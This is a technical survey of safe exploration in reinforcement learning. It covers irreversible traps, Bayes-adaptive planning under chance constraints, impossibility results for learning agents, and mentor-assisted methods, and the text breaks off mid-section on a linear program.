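# Safe exploration by learning agents under chance constraints on irreversible harm

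## Learning agents, beliefs and irreversible harm

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how an unfamiliar environment works without doing lasting damage. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) chooses actions, observes the results and gradually learns which actions work best. The agent has to experiment, and some of its experiments will turn out badly. In a video game, that means losing a few points and restarting, but a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to hover can't start over.

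In one family of methods, the agent starts with a probability distribution over the facts it does not know. It works out in advance how each possible observation would change that distribution, and considers only plans whose probability of irreversible harm stays below a fixed limit. How much protection this gives depends on where the distribution comes from and how accurately a computer can update it.

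### States, policies and traps

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which the results count. Where a task has no natural end, researchers often use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is the average total reward, discounted if necessary, that it collects from a given starting state.

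If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a good policy can be found by computation, which is called planning. Learning is needed when the probabilities are unknown.

The model represents permanent harm as an absorbing state $h$, where $P(h \mid h,a) = 1$ for every action $a$, so the agent can never leave. More generally, the harm may be a set of states $H$ that the agent can move within but cannot leave under any policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a skier who avoids going down into a valley with no lift because there is no way back up, even though the skiing there may be fine. The designer has to specify which absorbing states count as harm, since a rover that has finished its mission and shut down is also in an absorbing state.

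### Why ordinary exploration needs a way back

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so learning algorithms also encourage it to try unfamiliar actions. The crudest method is to pick an action at random every so often. A more systematic method, optimism, makes untested actions look attractive until the agent has tested them enough. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, does this by giving every poorly known transition a bonus equal to the largest reward available anywhere in the MDP. Neither method distinguishes untested actions that would waste a minute from those that would wreck the machine.

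These methods nevertheless come with strong guarantees, and it is worth seeing what the guarantees rest on. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study an optimistic algorithm called UCRL2 and bound its regret, the reward it loses over $T$ steps compared with a policy that was optimal from the start. Their bound depends on a quantity they call the diameter $D$ of the MDP. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average; $D$ is the longest of these average travel times. With high probability the regret is at most of order

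$$D\,|S|\,\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Four times as many steps mean only about twice the regret, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The diameter appears because a bad experiment can drop the learner in a poor region from which the trip back takes about $D$ steps, and the learner loses up to one unit of reward on each of them. The same paper has a lower bound showing that every algorithm must suffer regret that grows with $D$ in some MDPs.

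So the bound on loss grows with the time it takes to undo a mistake. If the MDP contains a trap, the diameter $D$ is infinite and the bound does not limit the loss. Auer and colleagues remark that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for any interesting bound of this kind.

Safety researchers usually call an MDP ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Moldovan and Abbeel use the word this way, as do Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Auer and colleagues call such an MDP "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for the stricter case in which every policy eventually visits every state. The weaker property is the relevant one for irreversible harm because it is enough to make every mistake repairable. It does not hold for most physical machines, which, as Moldovan and Abbeel point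 out, would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

Some algorithms can learn in MDPs with infinite diameter. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, show that optimistic algorithms do badly when the model contains states that no policy can reach. The algorithm assigns those states the maximum reward, keeps searching for a route to them, and loses reward at a constant rate forever. Their own algorithm, TUCRL, stops trying a transition after enough failed attempts, which restores regret that grows with $\sqrt{T}$. However, it assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This assumption excludes the states where irreversible harm occurs, which the agent can enter but not leave.

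Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or not, that errors are recoverable. They reduce the difficulty to a choice between two actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so it cannot safely test or ignore either action. The related paper *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) attributes the usual indifference to risk to the assumption that any single action has bounded expected regret. It drops that assumption, so that one action can cause unlimited loss.

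A less obvious way to assume the problem away is to judge the agent only from the state it has ended up in. An agent at the bottom of a pit then counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues note that "asymptotic optimality", a standard goal for learners in very general environments, judges agents this way. They prove, under a further assumption, that agents meeting this goal end up destroyed or incapacitated.

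A defender of ordinary exploration can answer that a robot need not learn by crashing. It can learn in a simulator or a laboratory, where someone can always reset it, and an engineer can hard-code a few rules against the obvious disasters. Much of robotics works this way, and it is probably the right approach where the engineer can list the possible failures beforehand. Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet a situation that its training did not include, and must then learn in the field or refuse to act.

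### From an unknown parameter to a belief

To learn safely in the field, the agent needs some way to tell a probable disaster from an improbable one before it has seen either. The Bayesian approach supplies this with a prior. Write $\theta$ for the unknown parameter, a fixed fact about the environment such as the firmness of a patch of soil or the whole table of transition probabilities. The prior $b_0(\theta)$ is the probability that the agent gives to each value of $\theta$ before acting. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, Bayes' rule turns the current belief $b$ into a new one:

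$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(s' \mid s,a,\theta')\,b(\theta')}.$$

The result is the posterior. Values of $\theta$ that made the observation likely gain probability, and the others lose it. (For a continuous parameter, integrals replace the sums.)

Sometimes an agent can update its beliefs just by counting outcomes. Suppose $\theta$ is the probability that a wheel slips on a drive, and the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1, which spreads belief evenly between 0 and 1. After ten drives with two slips, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 9, whose mean is 0.25. When an action has more than two possible outcomes, a Dirichlet prior can be updated in the same way.

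Researchers work out how an agent should act on its beliefs by treating the unknown parameter as part of the state. The full state becomes the pair $(s,\theta)$, in which the agent sees $s$ but not $\theta$, and $\theta$ never changes. The learning problem thus becomes a planning problem in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP with a hidden component. There was already a standard way to plan in POMDPs. The agent cannot see the hidden state, but it can always compute its own belief about it, so it can plan over beliefs as though they were states. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes this construction.

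When the physical state is visible and only the parameter is hidden, the result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs $(s,b)$ of a physical state and a belief. The chance of moving to $s'$ is the average over the parameter values that the agent still considers possible,

$$P(s' \mid s,b,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\theta),$$

and once $s'$ is in, Bayes' rule fixes the new belief $b'$ with no further randomness. Nothing about the dynamics of this larger process is unknown, so a planner can in principle solve it outright, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out. The value of the best policy satisfies

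$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b') \Big].$$

The belief $b'$ on the right-hand side distinguishes this from ordinary planning. An action that yields no immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to beliefs from which the agent will choose better, so the equation accounts for the value of information without an exploration bonus. The same calculation can also include the danger of learning.

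The number of reachable combinations of state and belief grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $|S|$ possible outcomes at every step, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $|S|^t$ combinations after $t$ steps, or ten billion for ten states and ten steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a more recent overview, calls the equation computationally intractable and refers readers to approximations.

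The construction dates back to 1961, when Feldbaum worked on "dual control", a branch of control theory in which the controller explicitly represents uncertainty about a system's parameters while steering the system. In the same year, Richard Bellman noticed that adaptive control of a Markov chain becomes an ordinary dynamic program, with known transitions, once the state includes a probability distribution over the unknown parameter. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites Martin's 1967 work and Duff's 2002 work for the details, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit Duff with the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

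### Two ways to limit harm

Nothing in the equation for $V^*$ prevents the agent from accepting a large chance of disaster in exchange for a large enough reward. A designer who objects to that trade has to add a constraint, and there are two common forms. The expected-cost constraint gives each step a cost $c(s,a)$ and limits the average total:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{b_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le C.$$

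The chance constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters the harm set within the horizon:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{b_0}\big(s_t \in H \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \le \Delta.$$

The subscript $b_0$ means that the average and the probability are taken over both the unknown parameter and the randomness in each run. $\Delta$ is the harm limit. An expected-cost constraint limits an average, so many runs with little harm can offset a rare run with very severe harm. A chance constraint limits the probability that any harm occurs, regardless of how severe the harm is or how well the other runs go.

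A constraint on expected total cost is equivalent to a chance constraint on harm if the cost is 1 on the step when the agent enters $H$ and 0 on every other step. The agent never leaves $H$, so the total is 1 on a harmful run and 0 on a harmless one, and its average is exactly the probability of harm. This equivalence requires the cost to be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, harm at step 100 would count for less than a hundredth of immediate harm, and a planner could meet its constraint by delaying the harm.

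Expected-cost constraints are usually studied in the theory of constrained MDPs, for which Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. Chance constraints come from operations research, where Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced them in the late 1950s for planning under random conditions. Under such conditions, a plan that works in every possible case may be too expensive or may not exist.

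Moldovan and Abbeel applied this type of constraint to exploration. They call a policy $\delta$-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the belief. A safety level of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a harm limit of 0.01, where the harm is being unable to get home. They also explain why some simpler definitions fail. A list of forbidden states or actions is not enough, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how many times it repeats the action. Requiring that a way home exist in every environment the agent considers possible is not enough either. If the way home is to the left in half of those environments and to the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal, an agent that does not know which half it is in cannot reliably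 get home, even though it knows that a safe route exists.

Their third counter-example shows that safety depends on the whole belief and not only on its average, although using the average would make the computation much easier. Suppose that a gate opens on every push in half of the possible environments and never opens in the other half. In the average environment, each push succeeds with probability one half, so an agent that keeps pushing is nearly certain to get out. In reality, it gets out with probability one half, however long it pushes, because $\theta$ is the same on every attempt.

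### A rover at the foot of a slope

For example, suppose a rover's goal is to cross a slope. The unknown parameter $\theta$ is the condition of the soil, either firm or loose. If a crossing goes wrong, the rover gets stuck permanently, so "stranded" is an absorbing state and the only member of $H$. The rover can choose not to cross, and it can probe the soil before deciding. Probing is harmless and gives a reading of "firm" or "loose" that is correct nine times out of ten. The harm limit $\Delta$ is 0.01.

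| | Slope is firm | Slope is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that crossing strands the rover | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the probe reads "firm" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the probe reads "loose" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Crossing at once strands the rover with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0209,$$

about twice the limit, so the chance constraint forbids it. Nearly all of that risk comes from the unlikely case of loose soil. An optimistic explorer would go straight up, on the grounds that it has never tried the slope before.

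If the rover probes and reads "firm", the posterior probability of loose soil is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.01}{0.82} \approx 0.012,$$

and if it reads "loose",

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.09}{0.18} = 0.5.$$

The second number surprises many people. It arises because firm soil is nine times as common as loose soil, so even a probe that is right 90 percent of the time gives false alarms exactly as often as correct warnings.

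### Three questions for the evidence

The rover's calculation can be done exactly because there are two kinds of soil, the probabilities are given, and Bayes' rule takes one line. Under those conditions, whether a planner can keep the probability of harm below $\Delta$ is a mathematical question. Every policy has a definite probability of harm under the exact posterior, but the planner has to find a good policy among those that respect the limit, over a tree of possible futures that grows exponentially. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general.

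Even if the planner succeeds, its bound may not hold in the environment where the agent actually is. The figure of 0.0209 is an average over the prior. The soil under the rover is either firm, with a risk of 0.001, or loose, with a risk of 0.2. A limit on the average (a prior-average guarantee) is weaker than a limit on the risk in the real environment (a true-parameter guarantee). The prior may also be wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports simulations in which Bayesian agents chose repeatedly between gambles, one of which offered a high reward but could hide a trap. When their prior was badly wrong in treating the world as mostly safe, the agents kept choosing the trapped option and suffered high rates of catastrophe. Theorists commonly assume, as *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) does, that the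 prior gives the true environment at least some weight. Evidence can then raise that weight later, but the assumption alone puts no useful limit on the harm that happens first.

The bound may not hold when the planner's belief is only approximate. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible outside small or conveniently structured problems. Plaut and colleagues raise this as a drawback of an earlier safe-learning method, which had to assume a finite number of hypotheses to avoid it. In practice the planner uses a set of samples or the output of a trained model, and the belief error $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that this approximation and the exact posterior give to the same event. Even a modest error can matter when the danger comes from an unlikely case. For example, a handful of samples from the rover's prior may contain no loose soil, and a planner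 that relied on them would put the risk of crossing at 0.001 and send the rover up the slope.

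## Proofs of what a learning agent cannot guarantee

An agent may be unable to keep its probability of irreversible harm below $\Delta$ for two reasons. Sometimes a safe plan exists and the agent's belief contains enough information to identify it, but the computation would take too long. A faster computer or a more conservative approximation can help. In other cases, the agent has observed nothing that distinguishes the safe action from the irreversibly harmful one, and more computation cannot supply that information.

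### Safe plans that are hard to find

Moldovan and Abbeel proved a computational limit for their own definition of safety, under which an agent recalled from exploring must probably be able to get home. In full, the agent starts at a home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $\tau$ someone recalls it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a single $\pi_r$ for which

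$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi_o}_{\theta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits^{\pi_r}_{\theta}\big(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_\tau\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \delta.$$

The probability inside the brackets is the chance that the agent gets home from the state it is in when it is recalled. The two averages are taken over the agent's path up to the recall and over the environments in the belief. Moldovan and Abbeel usually recall the agent with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means about a hundred steps of exploration on average.

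Each of their three counterexamples shows that one simplification of this formula fails. One simplification replaces the policies with a list of safe states and actions. In the counterexample, two policies both begin with action $a$. One then mostly alternates between $a$ and $b$ and is safe at level 0.8, while the other repeats $c$ forever and is certain to reach a dead end. Repetition alone can also make a policy unsafe. If an action breaks the machine 2 percent of the time, the machine has a 96 percent chance of surviving two uses and a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty.

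Another simplification lets the return policy differ from one environment to the next:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta\sim b}\big(\text{some } \pi_r \text{ certainly leads home in } \theta\big) \;\ge\; \delta.$$

If the way home is equally likely to be to the left or to the right, the probability that a route home exists is 1, because one exists in both cases. Under the proper definition, the agent must commit to a single return policy, which succeeds with probability at most one half.

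The remaining simplification replaces the unknown $\theta$ with the average transition probabilities. For the gate that either always opens or never does, the averaged model gives a 1023 in 1024 chance of getting out within ten pushes, but the real chance is still one half. Because the same unknown $\theta$ can affect every step, the calculation has to find the probability for the whole journey under each value of $\theta$ before averaging.

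This also makes the constraint computationally hard to enforce, which Moldovan and Abbeel prove by a reduction from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$U_1$ or not $U_2$ or $U_5$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. They turn the formula into a map. Home is a state $D$, from which the agent can move to a state $S$. The way back from $S$ to $D$ leads through one state for each clause, and at each clause the agent picks which of the three terms to pass through. It can leave a term's state only if that term is true. The agent's belief gives every assignment the same probability.

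An agent that walks to $S$ and waits for the recall has some chance of getting home if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast general test for safety would therefore make it possible to solve 3SAT, and every other problem in the class NP, quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

The theorem is about whether any safe policy exists, but in this map the agent can stay at $D$, which is perfectly safe, so the construction instead makes it hard to check whether a given trip is safe. The safety level in the proof is tiny because a formula with $m$ variables may have only one solution among $2^m$ assignments, but the problem is no easier at realistic levels. If 98 percent of the belief is on an environment in which every move succeeds, the agent gets home with probability slightly more than 0.98 if the formula has a solution and exactly 0.98 if it doesn't.

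NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. Moldovan and Abbeel avoid it by using a stricter constraint that a computer can check quickly but that also rejects some safe policies.

### Guessing where nobody has answered

A stricter constraint does nothing for an agent that lacks the relevant information. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this limit in a model with very little else in it. In each round $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

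$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The product makes this a much harsher standard than an average. An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 looks excellent on average and has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. It gets one kind of help, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor has shown a safe action for a similar input, using that action for the current input lowers the payoff by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

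Even so, if the share of rounds in which an algorithm asks the mentor shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1, so the agent almost never survives where the mentor certainly would. This holds even if the inputs are independent random points between 0 and 1 and the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs beforehand.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has payoff 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to $1-L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because the two payoffs are equal at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer in one section gives no information about its neighbour. If the agent asks far fewer than $f$ questions, it gets no answer in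 most sections and has to guess there.

With $f=T$, the dips are so shallow that, over a long run, even an agent that is wrong in every round survives with probability at least about $e^{-L/2}$, or 61 percent for $L=1$. The sections therefore have to be fewer and wider, with $f$ well above the number of questions and well below $T$. Plaut and colleagues set $f$ to roughly the geometric mean of $T$ and the number of questions.

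Suppose $L=1$ and the agent asks a thousand questions in a million rounds. There are about 32,000 sections, and the agent guesses wrong in about half a million rounds. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 126,000, so the agent's overall chance of survival is about 2 percent. Trial and error would hardly help, because the agent survives a round more than 99.99 percent of the time even when it takes the worst action in this example.

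The construction is artificial because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern from one section to the next. A real surgeon or driver is more predictable than coin tosses, and attempts to avoid the theorem's conclusion start from this predictability.

### Why eventual optimality conflicts with survival

That agent comes to harm because it guesses. An agent can also come to harm because its performance goal requires it to keep experimenting, as Cohen and colleagues show for asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1.

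Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The further assumption, "No Heaven", is that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. From this they derive the Try Everything Lemma, which is that for any computable policy, any number of steps, and any recognisable situation that keeps coming back, the agent will follow that policy for that many steps from that situation infinitely often.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an asymptotically optimal agent tries something nine times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the tenth try, then pay the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the agent's observations cannot rule it out because the agent never makes the tenth try. There, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so the gap never closes and the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The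 same argument works for any finite number of tries.

If some course of action has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, and the chance to take it keeps returning, the agent takes it infinitely often. The probability of surviving $k$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero, so the agent is eventually destroyed. The only alternative is that the opportunities stop coming. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because, they argue, a real-world agent with no way left to get itself destroyed has lost most of its power to act. They compare it to a mental hospital taking away its patients' pens. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that reach optimality only on average over time.

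Earlier work had shown that agents with low regret in trap-free environments fall into traps in environments that have them. This result goes further because it applies to asymptotic optimality, a much more lenient goal. An agent can be asymptotically optimal whatever mistakes it has made, whereas low regret requires it to match what was possible from the beginning.

The theorem does not bound when the harm occurs, however, so an agent might run safely for centuries first. It also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

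They illustrate how with a small example. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step $i$ and pays 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the case where that step never comes and probability $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible $i$, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start, and otherwise sticking with action 0, is worth

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875,$$

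which beats the 0.5 from never trying. Suppose the agent also tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103, and a further try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455.$$

That is less than 0.5, so the agent gives up on action 1. If the payments were due to start at step 200, the agent will never discover them. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the consequences of the alternative.

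### What a mentor can supply

The other response is to have the agent learn about danger from a mentor's choices instead of by experiment. The proposals differ in how much they require of the mentor and in what the agent must already know.

Plaut and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. In the coin-toss construction, the mentor's class has VC dimension $f$, which grows without limit as $T$ grows. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any one place. If an adversary may pick each input, their proof relies on a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition. They show that some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension are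 still learnable against such an adversary, but leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

Their algorithm combines a standard method called Hedge with a distance check. Hedge keeps a weight on each candidate policy, lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before acting on that policy, the agent checks whether the mentor has ever taken the proposed action for a nearby input, and asks the mentor if not. Hedge keeps the number of disagreements with the mentor small, and the distance check limits how much harm each one can do.

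For inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. So the total probability of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own goes to zero, as does the share of rounds in which the agent asks. The proof does not guarantee that the mentor is safe, since an agent that matches a reckless mentor also has vanishing regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliable mentor exists.

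In that model, inputs don't depend on the agent's earlier actions, and only survival counts. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to MDPs with irreversible dynamics, infinitely many states and no resets, where the agent must also earn reward. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned on the mentor's own path, so if the agent falls into a trap in the first step, the reward it loses in every later step counts against it.

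The same algorithm works. If the agent's total probability of permanently leaving the mentor's course is at most $p$, it loses at most about $pT$ in reward over $T$ steps. Its average loss per step is therefore at most about $p$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

Both the regret and the number of questions now grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would involve about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten, which is more than half of all steps. Descriptions of real situations usually have far more than ten dimensions, so the result shows that safe learning is possible in principle but is of little use to engineers at present. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practice. The algorithm also needs perfect measurements of how similar two states are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

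Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) requires more of the mentor but provides a stronger guarantee. According to Plaut and colleagues, the mentor must take only safe actions and must have some chance, however small, of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible reward as its discount factor approaches 1, even if the mentor usually performs poorly. The agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there, as Cohen and colleagues explain, so each demonstration shows that the action is safe in that state. The method relies on states recurring, and Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true one. This result does not contradict the theorem about asymptotic optimality, which concerns agents that must succeed in every computable environment.

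For environments without such structure, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more often it asks the mentor to act. Because its prior contains finite uncertainty, the probability of asking goes to zero, and in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor need not be skilled, but its policy must be among the candidates Mentee considers. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor's, and the rest of its behaviour has no safety guarantee. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly, with disastrous results.

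*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is meant to close that gap. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It tends to ask when the mentor looks likely to earn much more than the worst-case value of the chosen policy.

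Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's prior includes the mentor's policy and the true environment, and they assume nothing else about the mentor. As with Mentee, the agent's performance at least matches the mentor's in the limit, while its questions to the mentor die out. They also state that the designer can choose the set of models and $\beta$ so that, with probability as high as desired, the agent will never cause a given kind of event before the mentor has. The designer does not need to know how to describe the event, only that its description is not too complex.

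In the Try Everything argument, an asymptotically optimal agent has to repeat an experiment because some model that fits everything observed so far predicts a very high reward on the next try. A pessimistic agent refrains from the experiment because another model that also fits those observations predicts disaster. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the pessimistic agent cannot be computed exactly, and its mentor can still cause a catastrophe by mistake.

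### What a prior rules out

In a sense, a Bayesian agent can escape these results without a mentor, because it can use its prior to judge which actions are probably safe instead of guessing. But this protection comes entirely from the prior excluding some environments or giving them low probability.

In the simplest case, an agent must choose between two untested actions, left and right, one permanently good and the other ruinous. If it goes left with probability $p$, its probability of ruin is $1-p$ in the environment where left is safe and $p$ in the environment where right is safe. These add up to 1, so the probability of ruin is at least one half in at least one of the two environments. This bound holds however the agent chooses $p$, even if it uses a prior.

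A prior can change only the agent's average probability of harm across environments. If the agent assigns probability 0.99 to the environment where left is safe and goes left, this average is 0.01, which meets a harm limit of $\Delta=0.01$. In the environment where right is the safe action, the agent is still certain to be ruined.

The impossibility theorem for mentors can be read in the same way. Plaut and colleagues first prove that agents fail on average over the coin tosses, then conclude that at least one pattern of tosses is bad for each agent. The average-case result applies even to a Bayesian agent whose prior is exactly the coin-toss distribution and whose updating is flawless. Because that prior treats every pattern as equally likely, the agent's posterior stays at fifty-fifty in any section where it has never asked the mentor.

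A prior that links the sections does help. With 20 sections there are 1,048,576 patterns of safe actions. If the safe action changes at most once along the interval, from action 0 to action 1, only 21 remain, and the agent can find the switch from a few answers at well-chosen inputs. A finite VC dimension imposes this kind of restriction without probabilities. A prior can impose it less strictly, by giving irregular patterns a very small weight. The agent's average risk is then small, but its risk in an irregular environment is as large as before.

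The rover at the foot of the slope relies on such a restriction too. In its model, probing is harmless on both kinds of soil, and the designer has specified how often the probe errs. Suppose the designer adds a third kind of ground to the model, a thin crust that gives way as soon as the rover probes it. The rover has no harmless way to test for the crust, so it can probe within its harm limit only if the prior probability of crust is below one in a hundred. Otherwise it has to stay where it is, which is safe only because the model also assumes that standing still does no harm.

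## Proofs for an exact posterior: constrained Bayes-adaptive planning

Once a designer has chosen a prior and accepted what it rules out, the remaining task is to find the best plan whose risk stays within the limit. *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Poupart, 2012) formulates this problem by adding an expected-cost constraint to the Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2017) writes the same problem as a linear program, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. This defines the optimal plan exactly, but that plan is not always the one a designer would hope for. In the rover example, it sometimes sends the rover up the slope after the probe has indicated loose soil.

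### Counting as learning

Suppose the agent knows the states, actions, rewards and costs, but not the transition probabilities. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it keeps a count $n_{s,a,s'}$ for each possible next state $s'$. The starting counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet prior, and the designer chooses them. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it adds 1 to $n_{s,a,s'}$ and leaves the other counts alone. The belief-averaged transition probability is just a fraction of the counts:

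$$P(s' \mid s,n,a) = \frac{n_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''} n_{s,a,s''}}.$$

Suppose a robot keeps one set of counts for driving on gravel, starting at 7 for moving ahead, 2 for slipping back and 1 for tipping over. Its predicted risk of tipping over on the next drive is 1 in 10. If it moves ahead, the first count rises to 8 and the predicted risk falls to 1 in 11. If tipping over is irreversible, a robot that is still driving has never tipped over, so its predicted risk falls with every drive, at a rate determined by the starting counts alone.

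Using an average at each step may look like the mistake that Moldovan and Abbeel warned about with the gate that either always opens or never does. It avoids that mistake because the counts change along the way. Under the robot's belief, the chance of surviving ten drives is

$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{10}{11}\times\cdots\times\frac{18}{19}=\frac{9}{19}\approx 0.47,$$

which is the correct average over the unknown risk. A planner that kept the risk at 10 percent throughout would get $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$.

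If an agent keeps separate counts for every state and action, it learns nothing about one action from trying another, so it can discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical that an agent can learn about an action before taking it, so their method allows beliefs in which the unknowns are correlated. Kim and colleagues get a similar effect with a "tied" prior, in which a single unknown slip probability applies to every state and action. The tied prior also keeps the problem small. Their maze has 264 states and 5 actions, so a full table would need $264^2 \times 5$, or about 350,000 counts.

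### The linear program

The planner treats each pair $(s,n)$ of a physical state and a set of counts as one state of a larger MDP. The unknowns in the linear program are numbers $y(s,n,a)$, one for each action in each pair. Each is a discounted visit frequency, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,n)$, where a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. The program is

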